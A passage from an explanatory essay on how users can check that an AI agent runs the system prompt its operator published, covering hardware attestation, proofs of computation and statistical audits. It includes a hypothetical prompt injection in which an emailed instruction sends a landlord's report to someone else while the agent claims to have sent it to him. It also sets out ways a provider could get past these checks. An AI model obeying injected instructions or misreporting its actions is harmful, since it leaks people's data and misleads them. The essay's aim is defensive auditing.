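Attestation also requires Mr Ahmed to trust the hardware's manufacturer and, in Amazon's case, the cloud company, instead of Harrow. Their protections have failed before. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone with access to the machine extracts secrets by fitting a device between the memory modules and their slots. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD processors. An attacker with the right secret could sign false reports.

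Machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. If Harrow kept the machine in its own office, Mr Ahmed would have less reason to trust the report, because the people he was checking on could open the machine's case.

### A valid report and a misdirected email

Suppose Harrow moves its agent and an open-weight model into a TEE in a guarded data centre. The loader hashes the full assembled system prompt and signs replies as described above. Mr Ahmed verifies the attestation report, finds that the prompt's digest matches the published rules, and asks the agent to email him the rent report for 12 Mill Lane.

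The agent searches the inbox for the report. The search tool returns a stranger's email containing an injected instruction to send all reports on 12 Mill Lane to Ms Byrne. The model follows the instruction and the agent tells Mr Ahmed that it has sent his report, but the attestation still passes every check.

| Question | Does the attestation settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the approved loader run in a genuine TEE? | Yes, if the manufacturer's keys are safe |
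| Did the loader give the model the published system prompt? | Yes |
| Did anyone change the agent's reply to Mr Ahmed on the way? | No one did, because its hash matches |
| Was the text from the inbox safe to obey? | No |
| Did the model follow the published rules? | No |
| Did the report go to Mr Ahmed? | No |

The loader could also hash each tool result. This wouldn't stop the injection, but an investigator with a copy of the email could later prove that it was in the model's input, even if Harrow denied receiving it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes hashing the model's whole input for this kind of audit. In that design, software also strips invisible text from applicants' documents and records any suspicious changes. Bicakci accepts that new ways of hiding instructions could get past the software.

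Mr Ahmed would learn more from an attestation of what the agent may do. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. Harrow could also have the measured software enforce a fixed rule that the agent may email a landlord's reports only to that landlord's registered address. The attestation report would then show that this rule was in force, and the software would block the email to Ms Byrne even though the model had obeyed the stranger.

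The kind of guardrail matters because attestation would prove that it had run even when it missed unsafe content. Jin and colleagues tested one that relies on a language model, and it caught only 54% of such content. They warn that a developer could also look for text that gets past it, since its code is public.

### Checking the computation

Another approach looks for traces of the prompt in the model's calculations. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use the list of numbers that the model's last layer computes before it chooses each token. A different prompt changes these numbers. The method works as follows:

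1. While generating a reply, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers at every 32nd token and encodes them in a proof of 258 bytes.
2. A checker runs the same model on the agreed prompt and the finished reply. The model can process the whole text at once, so this is much faster than writing the reply.
3. The checker compares the two sets of numbers. Different GPUs round slightly differently, so the check allows small deviations. It fails if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the finer digits differ too much.

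The researchers tested three secret additions to the prompt: instructions to advertise a vitamin supplement when users asked about health, to avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty, and to praise tacos. These produced at least 67 mismatches, while honest runs on different hardware and software produced at most 28. The method classified every case correctly. For a model with 13 billion parameters, committing to the numbers took the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

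Those tests don't cover a provider that produces the reply and the proof in separate runs. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a cheaper model could write the reply while the advertised model only computes the numbers for the proof. The same method should hide an altered prompt. The provider would generate the reply with its secret prompt, run the advertised model once on the published prompt followed by that reply, and build the proof from that second run. The checker would do the same calculation and get matching numbers. To catch this, the checker would also have to test whether the model would have chosen those words after the published prompt. Ong and colleagues also expect small changes to a prompt to be harder to detect than the ones they tried.

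Other methods reduce the work. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that their method adds 0.97% to the provider's time and 0.12% to the checker's for a Llama 2 model, and that the checker does not need a GPU. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider stores about 1 kilobyte per token and has to prove its work only when an auditor, posing as an ordinary user, picks a reply to examine.

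TOPLOC needs a checker who has the model's weights and the full prompt, which rules out closed commercial models. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to remove that requirement with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The provider publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its weights, hidden prompts and method of choosing tokens while concealing them. Each reply then comes with a proof that it came from a computation consistent with the commitment. The proof checks the entire hidden prompt against the commitment each time without revealing it, but checks only random samples of the much larger computation.

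Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but producing one took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. The default settings also accept a reply even if just under half its tokens break the rule for choosing them. This may catch a provider that uses a cheap model throughout, but changing a few tokens could redirect one of Harrow's payments. Song acknowledges that the method may miss small changes to the output and doesn't verify that what tools return is true.

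### Comparing the answers

An auditor with no access to the machine can test the agent by asking it questions. She gives the published prompt to a trusted copy of the same model, asks it a set of questions many times, and records the answers. Then she asks Harrow's agent the same questions and measures the difference, T, between the two sets of answers. To see whether chance could explain T, she shuffles the labels that record which system gave each answer and measures the difference again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If T is larger than 95% of the shuffled results, she concludes that the systems differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

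Such a test doesn't identify the cause of a difference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats lower numerical precision, further training, an injected prompt and a different model as the same finding. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes a way to monitor for changes that needs little computation, by comparing features of the wording in a model's output, and examines whether this can reveal subtle prompt injections.

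Wang and colleagues measured how prompts affect two tests of this type. They tried three system messages on five small models without changing the weights. A test that compares the text of answers detected a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test in 8. The researchers count these as false alarms because they want to identify models, but for someone checking the prompt they are correct detections. Even a system message containing only a space caused the text comparison to flag three of the five models, so a positive result may not indicate a meaningful change to the prompt.

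Their own test compares which tool a model picks from several that do the same job. It flagged only one of the 15 cases, yet it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. An audit takes 1,000 queries and costs less than a dollar. In principle, an auditor could combine the two kinds of test and suspect the prompt when the text differs but the choice of tools doesn't. On live services, the text comparison flagged all five with surplus tokens, but also three of the four without.

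A provider can also cheat on only some requests. When half the requests went to GPT-4o and half to a smaller model, the tool test no longer detected the substitution. A hidden prompt on a narrow topic would be even harder to find, because an auditor who didn't ask about health would not see the vitamin advertisement.

### Keeping the prompt secret

Harrow may have good reason not to publish its whole prompt. If a thief knew that payments under £300 needed no approval, he would send an invoice for £299. Bicakci's grant agency has a similar problem, because applicants who could read its scoring rules would tailor their applications to them.

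| Evidence | Can the prompt stay secret from the checker? | Whom the checker still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | No | The operator |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, behind a digest | The hardware's maker, the data centre, and whoever reviewed the loader |
| Rerunning the model, as in TOPLOC | No | The provider, not to build its proof from a second run |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Whoever reviewed the proof system |
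| Statistical test | No, since the checker needs it for comparison | The source of the comparison copy, and the provider not to treat test questions differently |

In Bicakci's design, an agency publishes signed hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt in a public log. A trusted execution environment later signs a record linking those hashes to each application and its score. An applicant can then confirm that the agency used the approved prompt without reading it. But the hash doesn't reveal whether the prompt is fair, so an unfair prompt would pass the same check for every applicant.

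Someone therefore has to read the prompt. An auditor could read it in confidence and sign a statement that the prompt with this digest forbids sending one landlord's reports to another. Mr Ahmed would then have to trust the auditor's reading and whoever keeps the list of approved digests. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest.

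A plain digest may also reveal the secret. Someone who knew the rest of Harrow's prompt could hash versions with limits of £100, £200 and £300 until one matched. Harrow can prevent this by prepending a long random value s to the prompt p and publishing C = H(s ‖ p). It would give s and p only to the auditor.

Harrow could instead hash each section separately and show Mr Ahmed only the rule about landlords' reports. But a hidden section might say that the rule doesn't apply to him, so the auditor would still need to read everything.

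A model can also reveal its prompt in its answers. *PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a statistical test that checks each reply for such leaks, with a setting that trades missed leaks against false alarms. A simpler option for Harrow is to move its payment limit to the enforcement point, where the model never reads it, and publish the rest of the prompt.
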